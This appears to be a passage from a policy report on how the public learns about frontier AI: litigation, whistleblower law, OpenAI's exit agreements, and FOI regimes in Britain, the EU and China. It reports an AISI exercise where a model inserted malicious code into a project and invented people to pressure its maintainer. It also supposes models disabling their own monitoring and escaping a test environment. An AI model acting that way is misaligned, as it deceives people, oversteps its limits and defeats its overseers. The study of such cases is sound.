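Discovery reveals more about a company than FOIA could, even if Congress extended the act to private firms. Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold confidential business information, whereas a company in a lawsuit must usually hand it over under a protective order. Lawyers can also ask a witness what an ambiguous email meant, while FOIA does not require an agency to explain its records.

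The expense of a lawsuit is a serious barrier. xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets, and a judge dismissed the case for the second time in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced an engineer to take them (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*, 2026). OpenAI then asked for $1 million in legal fees, though the case never reached trial (Stanciuc, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, 2026). People without such money depend on lawyers who work for a share of the damages, and these lawyers prefer claims that could pay well. Copyright law offers fixed damages for each work, which helps explain why the public knows more about pirated books than about failed safety tests.

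Lawsuits can be fast when a plaintiff faces immediate harm. Lin temporarily blocked the Pentagon's action 17 days after Anthropic sued, and by then Michael had given two sworn statements. By contrast, Protect Democracy waited 12 weeks after its FOIA request to receive a list of documents it could not read.

### Do arbitration clauses close the channel?

Many companies require customers and employees to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. OpenAI's standard terms for American consumers have included such a clause. Arbitrators usually allow less discovery than courts, hold hearings in private and do not publish their decisions. Companies argue that arbitration is cheaper and quicker for both sides, which is often true of small claims. Under these clauses, a hundred users with the same complaint about a model may each go through a separate, closed hearing.

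These arbitration clauses generally bind only people who have agreed to them. The authors whose books Anthropic downloaded had not agreed to one, and a stranger whose computer a model breaks into would not have either. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that an employee's arbitration agreement does not stop a government agency from suing the employer, so attorneys general can still sue over harm to users.

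Shareholders may face arbitration clauses next. In September 2025 the SEC announced that it would no longer delay a company's share offering over a charter or bylaw provision requiring investors to arbitrate their claims. A Delaware law passed that year appears to prevent companies incorporated there from adopting such provisions, but a developer could incorporate in another state.

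## Whistleblowers and nondisclosure agreements at AI companies

An AI company's engineers usually learn of a failed safety test long before investors or litigants do. Their information is not normally classified, so they are much less likely than government staff to face prison for talking about it, but they have signed contracts that restrict what they can say. An employee who breaks a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a promise to keep information confidential, can lose her job and be sued. Some companies have also asked staff for a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, which can cover even opinions and facts that are already public.

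No federal law specifically protects private employees who report dangers from AI. The nearest substitute is a programme for catching securities fraud.

### A tip to the SEC

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its response to the financial crisis. The programme works in three steps.

1. Someone sends the SEC a written tip about a possible breach of securities law. The tipster can stay anonymous by using a lawyer, and the law generally bars the SEC from revealing who sent it.
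2. If the SEC investigates and wins sanctions of more than $1 million, it posts a notice, and the tipster has 90 days to claim an award.
3. If the tip contained original information that led to the result, the SEC pays the tipster 10% to 30% of the money it collects.

A tip that led to a $20 million penalty would therefore earn between $2 million and $6 million, but only if the company paid. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) mentions a whistleblower who saved SEC staff significant time but received nothing because the agency had collected no money. When the largest possible award is $5 million or less and the tipster did nothing wrong, the SEC normally pays the full 30%. In larger cases, it may pay more to people who also reported the problem inside the company and less to those who waited too long or took part in the misconduct.

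The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, although two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. Only 11% of the tips concerned companies' disclosures and accounts, the category that would best fit a misleading statement about AI safety. The SEC awarded $60 million to 48 people that year. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that the SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million in fiscal 2026, which ended in September.

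Few tips earn an award, and awards come years after the tip. Awards also depend on the SEC bringing cases, and it is bringing fewer. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), a law firm note, reports that enforcement actions fell further in fiscal 2026, to 348.

### Contracts that get in the way

A whistleblower award is no use to an employee whose contract forbids her to contact the SEC. In 2011, the SEC therefore adopted Rule 21F-17, which bars anyone from impeding communication with its staff about a possible securities violation. The rule expressly prohibits enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to block such communication.

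The SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2015, against KBR, an engineering company. KBR had warned witnesses in internal investigations that it might fire them if they discussed their interviews without its lawyers' permission. The SEC fined KBR $130,000 even though it knew of nobody the warning had silenced. The wording of a contract can therefore break the rule even if the company never enforces the contract.

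The rule also applies to companies with no listed shares. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements let departing staff file complaints with the government but made them give up any whistleblower award. D. E. Shaw, a private investment firm, paid $10 million that year over agreements that restricted what its staff could disclose.

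Only the SEC can enforce the rule, so an employee cannot sue under it. The rule also protects only communication with the SEC, so it does not help someone who talks to a reporter or an independent evaluator.

### Two laws against retaliation

Dodd-Frank also lets a whistleblower sue an employer who punishes her, and she can win double her lost pay. But in 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously, in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers had complained to senior managers at a property company, which fired him before he told the SEC anything. Tips to the SEC reached a record in fiscal 2018, and Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018) describes the ruling as probably part of the reason.

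The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees from retaliation for reporting suspected fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. An employee must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days of the retaliation, and can go to court if the department takes more than 180 days to decide. Companies cannot force these claims into arbitration, though courts have let them do so with Dodd-Frank claims. However, Sarbanes-Oxley mainly covers listed companies and their contractors.

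By the time Anthropic listed in November, its employees had therefore gained a protection that OpenAI's will generally lack until their company lists. An OpenAI engineer who suspects fraud and tells only her manager has no protection under Dodd-Frank, and probably none under Sarbanes-Oxley. A California statute protects workers who report suspected lawbreaking to a supervisor, but she has a stronger claim to the federal remedy if she writes to the SEC before she raises the matter at work. This incentive to go to the SEC first undermines the agency's policy of rewarding people who report internally.

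### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and not to reveal that they had made the promise. If they refused, they could lose shares in its profits that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign. He said the equity he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

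Sam Altman wrote that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's equity, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to take back equity. He may not have read every clause before signing, but the threat was clearly part of the company's formal documents. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI was telling former staff that it would not cancel their equity and was releasing most of them from the promise. The exceptions were people whose agreements bound both sides.

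On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reproduced. They asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements that cover safety concerns and to create a way to raise such concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. If no such process existed, they wanted to be free to warn the public, as long as they protected trade secrets. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported OpenAI's reply that it valued debate and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline".

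On July 1, lawyers for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to SEC chair Gary Gensler about a formal complaint they had filed with the agency. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists the letter's four main allegations.

| What OpenAI's agreements allegedly did | Why it mattered |
|---|---|
| Banned criticism, with no exception for reports to the SEC | Staff might think that a tip would break their contract |
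| Required the company's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities | OpenAI would learn who was reporting it, and could refuse |
| Kept the agreements themselves confidential | Staff could not show regulators the terms |
| Made staff give up whistleblower awards | Staff would lose the financial reason to take the risk |

The consent requirement resembled KBR's, and the waiver of awards resembled Monolith's, so the SEC had already punished very similar terms. The lawyers asked the SEC to fine OpenAI even if the company had since changed its contracts, as it had done with KBR.

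Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who has long campaigned for whistleblowers, obtained the letter. On August 1, Grassley (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, how many employees had requested permission to talk to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted each request. Democrats in Congress also made inquiries. One group of senators noted in a U.S. Senate letter that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers, and asked whether OpenAI did the same.

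Altman posted the same day that OpenAI had in May voided the non-disparagement terms and its right to cancel vested equity. In October 2024 the company published a policy on how staff can raise concerns. Its answers to Grassley's questions about permission and investigations are not publicly known.

The SEC has not announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements. It does not normally comment on investigations, so outsiders cannot tell whether it found nothing wrong, dropped the matter or is still investigating. Press coverage had a much quicker effect, and OpenAI began to release its former employees within days of the Vox report, which depended on people willing to leak documents.

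### Dangers that break no law

Suppose an engineer finds that a model her company uses internally has been switching off its own monitoring, and that managers have decided to keep using the model. No general federal law forbids this. She can report possible fraud to the SEC if the company has told investors that its monitoring is reliable, but there may be no violation to report if it has told them nothing about monitoring.

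In the 2024 open letter, employees argued that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. According to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, the 22 groups that later wrote to the Senate in favour of a new law noted that insiders in technology had often exposed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". A 2016 trade secrets law has the same limitation. It protects people who give a company's secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

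In practice, a good lawyer can often find a securities claim. Developers publish many statements about safety, and a listed company's filings contain many more, so an insider may well find one that is false. Stephen Kohn, the OpenAI whistleblowers' lawyer, recommended anonymous complaints to the SEC or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission as the safest way to report AI dangers. His firm specialises in such cases, so it could benefit from this advice, but whistleblowers had few alternatives in 2024.

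The SEC can punish a company for misleading investors about a model, but its job is not to decide whether the model is safe to use. Even after a successful case, the company could correct its statement, pay the fine and keep running the same dangerous system.

### What SB 53 gives employees

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) advised the state that protecting whistleblowers can reveal more than developers choose to disclose. SB 53 put some of this advice into practice in January 2026.

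Under SB 53, a developer may not use a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. Broadly, the law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. These employees can also report breaches of SB 53. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with power to investigate. If the developer punishes them for reporting, they can sue. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

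The largest developers must also run an internal channel for reporting concerns anonymously. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and tell officers and directors about reports at least quarterly, except those whom a report accuses. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the reports the office has reviewed. These summaries could give the public a first rough count of how often insiders contact the state with concerns.

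The engineer in the example could use SB 53 without finding a fraud, but only if she is an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester would qualify, but a data-centre technician who noticed the same behaviour might not. Contractors do not qualify, although AI companies often use them to test models.

### The federal bill

Six U.S. senators, three from each party, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) on May 15, 2025. It went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and no later action is known. It is not law, and if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

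The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced AI system, or a breach of federal law connected with AI. It would also protect them if they report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. No contract could waive these rights or force a worker into arbitration first.

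| | Dodd-Frank | Sarbanes-Oxley | SB 53 | S. 1792 (not law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | Listed and unlisted | Mainly listed companies and their contractors | Frontier AI developers | Any business that pays someone for work |
| People protected | Anyone who has reported to the SEC and suffers retaliation at work | Employees | Employees who handle the most serious safety risks | Current and former employees and contractors |
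| Subject | Securities violations | Fraud and securities violations | Catastrophic risk, breaches of SB 53 | AI-related lawbreaking, unaddressed dangers, security lapses |
| Report to a manager protected? | Not by itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report to the press protected? | No | No | No | No |
| Award | 10% to 30% of sanctions | None | None | None |

S. 1792 would cover the engineer's discovery most clearly, because she could report that managers knew of a danger and left the model running. But the requirement that a danger be "substantial and specific" might exclude unlikely risks, as it might for government staff. The bill also would not create an office with the expertise to judge her report, so she might win her job back without anyone investigating the model.

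### The dismissals of October 2026

By October 1, 2026, OpenAI had confirmed parting ways with three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It told CBS News that they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), early reports suggested that some of the material had gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

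ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes the researchers' own account, which they gave in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and in posts on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep advanced models open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

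OpenAI replied on October 9 that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say publicly what information the three had mishandled.

The two accounts do not entirely contradict each other. The researchers could have broken a real rule while doing what they saw as safety work, and OpenAI could have enforced that rule more strictly because it disliked the work. To judge this, outsiders would need to see the messages, the rule and how the company had treated similar breaches. None of that is public, and a lawsuit is the most likely way it would become so.

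On the known facts, the whistleblower laws would probably not help the three much. METR is a private nonprofit, so telling it something does not count as reporting to the SEC, the attorney general or another federal authority. Telling another AI company does not count either. Even S. 1792 protects only reports to officials, Congress and people within the company. But outside evaluators are among the few people who can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous. A legislature could add approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients and require them to keep what they learn confidential.

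The researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. Staff do not know who was right, but knowing that three safety researchers talked to outsiders and lost their jobs can be enough to make them more cautious.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, over an alleged leak. He has said that his memo about poor security had earlier upset managers, and that the supposed leak was a planning document from which he had removed sensitive material. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, cautioned that this was only Aschenbrenner's side, though OpenAI had not replied after more than a week.

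### Why companies want confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to control what their staff share. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses the risks of letting outsiders examine a developer, including theft of a model's weights. It cites a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Unwritten knowledge about how a developer trains its models is also valuable to competitors and foreign governments, and an engineer can pass it on from memory.

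A company, like a government agency, can't let each employee decide which secrets are safe to share. Confidentiality may also make researchers more open about their failures.

These reasons justify nondisclosure agreements that protect technical details, but not a lifelong ban on criticism or a requirement to ask permission before contacting a regulator. Homewood and colleagues suggest precautions for outside reviewers who handle sensitive material, such as secure reading rooms, limited access and records of every file opened. An agency that received whistleblowers' reports could use the same precautions. Homewood and colleagues also note that employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior managers, so regular reviews could bring out some concerns before anyone has to become a whistleblower.

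### What the companies have promised

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reported in July 2025 that OpenAI was the only one of the seven developers it graded that had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI published it only after the scandal over its exit agreements. The policy gives staff several ways to report concerns internally, including an anonymous hotline. It also bans retaliation and confirms that staff may contact government agencies.

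In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its exit agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said that people who had signed them were free to say so and to raise safety concerns. That October, it added two promises to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff can anonymously report breaches of the policy to the official in charge of it, and no non-disparagement clause may stop anyone from publicly raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. These promises go further than OpenAI's policy on public criticism, but they do not free staff from their duty of confidentiality. A former employee could say that Anthropic's safeguards were weak, but might not be able to disclose the test results that proved it.

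Google's general code of conduct bans retaliation and offers a helpline, but has no special terms for dangers from AI. xAI's August 2025 risk framework mentioned only briefly that employees could report concerns about imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. SB 53 now requires the largest developers to have an anonymous reporting channel, but not to publish the rules for using it, so outsiders still cannot fully compare these channels. Companies can also change their voluntary policies, and the people who enforce them work for the executives whom a complaint may accuse.

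### Lessons from 30 cases

Beri and Baker studied how to design a government office for AI whistleblowers. They randomly sampled 30 whistleblower cases from lists kept by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia. They spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each case, recording up to 58 details from interviews and news reports. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries.

Of the 30 whistleblowers, all from famous cases, at least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, and money played some part for 27%. At least a third also held a grudge. At least 43% feared retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of between 43% and 57%. Famous cases cannot show what stopped people who stayed silent. The low figure for money is also a poor guide to whether awards work, because only four of the 30 used a legal process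 that could have paid them.

The study recommends an office that accepts anonymous tips, protects them from hackers, has enough staff to read them and advises people who are unsure whether they have found a violation. It also recommends a ban on retaliation and awards set as a percentage of the fine, higher than the SEC's 10% to 30% unless fines are very large. Beri and Baker argue that any false tips the awards attract do little harm as long as the office rarely acts on them. They found conflicting evidence on whether payment weakens people's moral reasons for reporting.

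The size of the fines may matter more than the percentage whistleblowers receive. At SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation, even a 30% award would be only $300,000. An engineer who expected to lose $5 million in future pay and shares would need a fine of nearly $17 million to break even at that rate. Awards also require someone to have broken a law, so even a generous programme would pay nothing to an engineer who reported dangerous but lawful conduct.

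## Britain, the European Union and China

American companies have revealed more about frontier AI in share offerings and lawsuits than agencies have under FOIA. Britain, the European Union and China also have public-records laws and rules on company disclosure. The gap between company and government disclosure is smallest in Britain, where the government's AI testers publish a good deal without being asked, and largest in China.

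### Britain's security exemptions

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone request records from public authorities, which normally have 20 working days to answer. A dissatisfied requester can complain for free to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which can order a release, and either side can then appeal to a tribunal. This process is much cheaper than suing in an American court. But the act does not cover the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, whereas the CIA and the NSA must at least respond to requests under the American FOIA.

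Section 23 of the act extends this secrecy to other departments' files. It exempts anything that the intelligence agencies or certain other security bodies supplied, directly or indirectly, and anything that relates to those bodies. According to the ICO's *Section 23*, a department does not have to show that disclosure would do harm, or to weigh the public interest, except for some historical records. "Relates to" includes indirect connections, though not remote ones. In a case about legal advice on a drone strike in Syria, a tribunal found that some of the analysis fell outside Section 23, but the requesters still did not get it because other exemptions protect legal advice.

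Section 24 covers other information that a department needs to withhold to safeguard national security. The ICO's guidance, *Section 24*, interprets this to mean that withholding must be "reasonably necessary", which is more than useful but less than essential. The department must then weigh the public interest in disclosure, which the American exemption for classified information does not require.

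Ministers can strengthen either exemption by signing a certificate. A Section 23 certificate is conclusive evidence that the information came from or relates to a security body. A Section 24 certificate establishes that national security requires the exemption, but the department must still weigh the public interest. This certificate can also cover records that do not exist yet. A tribunal can cancel it only if the minister had no reasonable grounds for signing.

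A department may also cite the two sections as alternatives, so that the requester cannot tell whether an intelligence agency was involved. The Upper Tribunal considered this practice in *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office v Information Commissioner, Williams and Others* (2021).

These exemptions could cover many of the test results held by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates frontier models. Any result that came from GCHQ would be exempt under Section 23. Section 24 could protect results for American models even if disclosure posed no direct danger to Britain. In an earlier case, a tribunal let the Ministry of Defence withhold a report on a US uranium facility, partly because releasing it might have led the United States to stop cooperating. Britain could make a similar argument about AI. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute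 tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted to examine new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI did.

### Why ARIA is outside the act

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds ambitious research that may fail, including work on AI safety. Parliament set it up in 2022 with a planned budget of £800 million and excluded it from the Freedom of Information Act. mySociety's *Freedom of Information is good, and stops bad things happening* (2022) lists the Queen and MI5 among the few other explicit exclusions.

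The government argued mainly that requests would burden a small organisation. In Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate* (2021), a record of the committee stage, the Conservative MP Virginia Crosbie pointed out that UKRI, the main public research funder, had a team solely to deal with more than 300 requests a year. In the House of Lords, the engineer Lord Broers drew on his own experience of industrial espionage and argued instead that companies invest in research only if they can keep the results to themselves (Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill*).

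Opponents replied that the act already protects commercial interests and that DARPA, the American military research agency that ministers modelled ARIA on, has to answer FOIA requests. News Media Association's *Peers Warn Excluding ARIA From FOI Will Damage Public Trust* reports that members of the Lords saw no evidence that requests would overwhelm ARIA. The ICO also wanted the act to cover ARIA. It later ruled that the government had to release its internal discussions of the exclusion, and experts quoted in openDemocracy's *Revealed* (2022) said these confirmed that the case for it was weak.

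In opposition, Labour supported bringing ARIA under the Freedom of Information Act, but ARIA was still exempt a year after the party took power, as a Liberal Democrat peer complained in Westminster Brief's *ARIA* (2025). The science minister, Lord Vallance, replied that ARIA publishes annual accounts and quarterly disclosures and complies with a separate law on environmental information. That law lets people request records of ARIA's climate research, but it would cover few of its records on AI.

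The burden argument is weak for an agency with £800 million, since a small team could probably handle a few hundred requests. But Parliament accepted it, and a future government could use it again for an AGI project with few staff and a large computing budget.

### What AISI releases when asked, and unasked

Freedom of information requests about AISI have revealed little about models. In September 2024 someone asked about an invitation-only conference that AISI was holding in San Francisco. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) gave the criteria for choosing guests but withheld their names as personal data. No such request is known to have led to the release of a test report or access agreement.

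Requests have revealed more about the government's other dealings with AI companies. In March 2026 a consultancy learned that the technology department had run no trials under its much-publicised memorandum with OpenAI, seven months after signing it (UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026)). The ICO let the same department withhold some details of ministers' meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment, on grounds of commercial interests and the effective conduct of public affairs (ICO, 2025). A tribunal ruled against the tax authority, which had refused to confirm or deny that it held records on its use of generative AI. The tribunal called the claimed harm speculative and ordered a proper answer (SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools*).

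Members of Parliament have had little more success getting information about AISI's work. In January 2026 one asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release. Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, refused to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting.

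AISI's own publications are far more informative. In December 2025 it published an overview of two years of testing, by which time it had examined more than 30 models. On August 4, 2026, it reported an accident of its own, only a week after discovering it. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that staff ran 122 times with several models. In ten runs, the models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

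AISI admitted that it had deliberately given the models internet access, had no live monitoring designed for the exercise, and had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. In October it published a further investigation into why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. No request under the act has produced comparable information about a frontier model.

But AISI chooses what to publish, and it relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI keeps much of its research private, has no regulatory powers and does not learn how companies train their best models. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). AISI's openness is also a doubtful guide to how a British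 AGI project would behave, because AISI tests other organisations' models and benefits from warning people about them, whereas a government that owned the leading system would have more to hide.

Unlike American law, British company law requires even unlisted companies to file annual accounts that anyone can read for free. Alphabet does not publish separate results for Google DeepMind, but the laboratory's main British company does. Its accounts showed a loss of £477 million for 2019, a profit of £44 million for 2020, and that its parent company had decided to write off £1.1 billion of its debt. Most of its income comes from other parts of Alphabet, so its profit depends largely on what the group decides to pay it. The accounts also don't cover what its models can do. In Britain, outsiders have been able to learn more about finances from companies and more about how models behave from the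 government.

### Access to documents in the European Union

A 2001 regulation gives EU citizens and residents a right to documents held by the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Each institution has 15 working days to answer a request and can extend that by another 15. An applicant who is refused can ask the institution to reconsider, then go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

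An institution must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, defence or international relations, however strong the public interest in the document. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests, legal advice or investigations, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It can release the most sensitive classified documents only if the body that produced them consents.

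Applicants sometimes win in court, but a win does not always get them the documents. In May 2025 the General Court annulled the Commission's refusal to give a *New York Times* journalist the text messages its president had exchanged with the head of Pfizer, because the Commission had not credibly explained why it could not find them. The judgment did not require the Commission to produce any messages.

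The regulation would be of little help with a government AGI project, because a member state would be more likely than the Commission to run one, and national law would then govern access. The EU's AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### What developers tell the Commission

The AI Act requires companies to give the Commission much more than they must publish. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including the computing power and energy used in training, and hand it over on request. Those with the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers must publish a summary of the training data. Under the voluntary code of practice, they also publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where necessary to deal with the risks.

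Article 78 of the act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the law to keep what they obtain confidential, in particular to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and national security. A journalist can still request a developer's incident report under the 2001 regulation and argue that the public interest overrides the company's. But in competition cases, EU judges have let the Commission presume that whole categories of documents are confidential without examining each one, and the Commission would probably ask for the same presumption in AI cases. As with California's SB 53, outsiders can see little of what developers must report to the authorities, apart from what the law also requires them to publish.

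The EU gives whistleblowers stronger protection than any of the American laws that cover AI companies. Since August 2, 2026, its 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to reports of AI Act breaches. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and shareholders as well as employees. They can report within the company or go straight to an authority, and the Commission's AI Office opened an online channel for them in November 2025. An employer that punishes someone who has reported must prove that it had another reason.

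The directive can protect a person who goes to the press. She must normally have reported the problem to an authority first and seen no proper action within the deadline, usually three months. She can skip that step if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that the authority would not deal with the problem.

The directive has three large gaps. It does not override laws on classified information, so it would offer little protection to staff on a secret government project. It covers breaches of EU law, and the AI Act may not apply to a model that a company uses only internally. Most frontier developers' engineers work in the United States, where a European right would be hard to enforce against an American employer.

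### China's information rules

China's Regulations on Open Government Information took effect in 2008. Since a 2019 revision, applicants no longer have to show that they need the information for their work, daily life or research. An agency has 20 working days to reply and can take another 20. The rules bind administrative agencies but give no right to the files of the armed forces or the Communist Party, which makes the most important decisions.

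Chinese agencies may not release state secrets or anything that could endanger national security, economic security or social stability. The state secrets law expressly covers science and technology. Since 2024 it has also required officials to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if they leaked. A rejected applicant can sue, but courts rarely question whether officials were right to call something secret.

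The exception can cover matters far from defence. In 2013 the environment ministry told a Beijing lawyer, Dong Zhengwei, that the results of a national survey of soil pollution were a state secret. The following year, after a public outcry, it published a summary showing that 16.1% of samples exceeded pollution limits. If the ministry could withhold soil data as a state secret, a request for test results on a government AI system would have almost no chance of success.

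Routine notices reveal some information instead. China's internet regulator publishes lists of registered generative AI services, which include the companies' names but no test results. Researchers at Georgetown University found 343 AI-related contracts in the Chinese military's published purchasing records from 2020. Such records show what officers were buying, though a secret programme would not advertise for suppliers.

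### Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek

The Chinese large language model developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, ten months before Anthropic listed in New York. Their prospectuses gave outsiders the first detailed accounts of any specialist frontier developer.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 312 million yuan in 2024; 191 million in the first half of 2025 | $30.5 million in 2024; $53.4 million in the first nine months of 2025 |
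| Net loss | 2.96 billion yuan, then 2.36 billion | $465 million, then $512 million |
| Research and computing | Computing services cost 1.15 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, 72% of research spending | Research cost $180 million in the first nine months of 2025, much of it for computing |
| Customers | About 85% of revenue from models installed on customers' own systems | Over 70% of revenue from outside mainland China, mostly from consumer apps |
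| Links to the state and large companies | State-backed investors; on a US export blacklist since January 2025 | Alibaba and Tencent among its shareholders |

Zhipu's computing bill for half a year was about six times its revenue, so it needed outside money to keep training models at that rate. Some of that money came from Chinese local government funds. MiniMax's net loss is less alarming than it looks because much of it, like Anthropic's, reflects a rise in the value of investors' holdings. Excluding such items, its loss for the nine months was $186 million.

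The prospectuses reveal less about the state. They show who owns shares, but not what officials asked of the companies or what government customers did with the models. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required a company listing abroad, including in Hong Kong, to get official approval before disclosing anything that involves state secrets. An investor therefore cannot conclude that a company does no military work because its prospectus mentions none.

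DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models startled American investors in January 2025, is not listed and does not have to publish such a document. China's company register shows its legal owners, but a private company can keep its revenue and profit out of the register's public reports. DeepSeek also does not have to reveal its customers, its total computing costs or any dealings with the state. In 2025 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services, and outsiders had no company filings to check this against.

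DeepSeek does publish detailed research papers, and it has volunteered some figures in them. It put the cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours of chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek acknowledged in the paper that this figure excluded earlier research and failed experiments, but many readers took it for the full cost of building the model. Zhipu's computing bill is much better evidence of what a Chinese developer spends, because it covers all the company's research over a fixed period and accountants examined it, though DeepSeek's papers give far more detail about how its models work.

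## One incident under four forms of ownership

Suppose a model escapes its test environment, enters a payroll company's computers and copies some files. Nobody is hurt. The developer notices a week later, when an alarm goes off on its own network. Who else finds out depends largely on the developer's legal form.

The payroll company's position is the same in every case. State laws require it to notify the people whose personal data it has lost, in many states within 30 to 60 days. It may announce the break-in sooner, but at first it knows only that someone got in.

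### The four cases

If the developer is a defence or intelligence agency running a classified programme, its main reporting duties are to Congress. A 2014 law on federal information security gives agencies seven days to notify several committees of a major breach, but officials decide which breaches are major, and the law was written with human intruders in mind. An intelligence agency should also tell the intelligence committees about a serious failure. No general federal law requires the agency to tell the payroll company, which might spend months looking for a criminal gang. If the company guessed the truth and sued, it would face sovereign immunity and the state secrets privilege.

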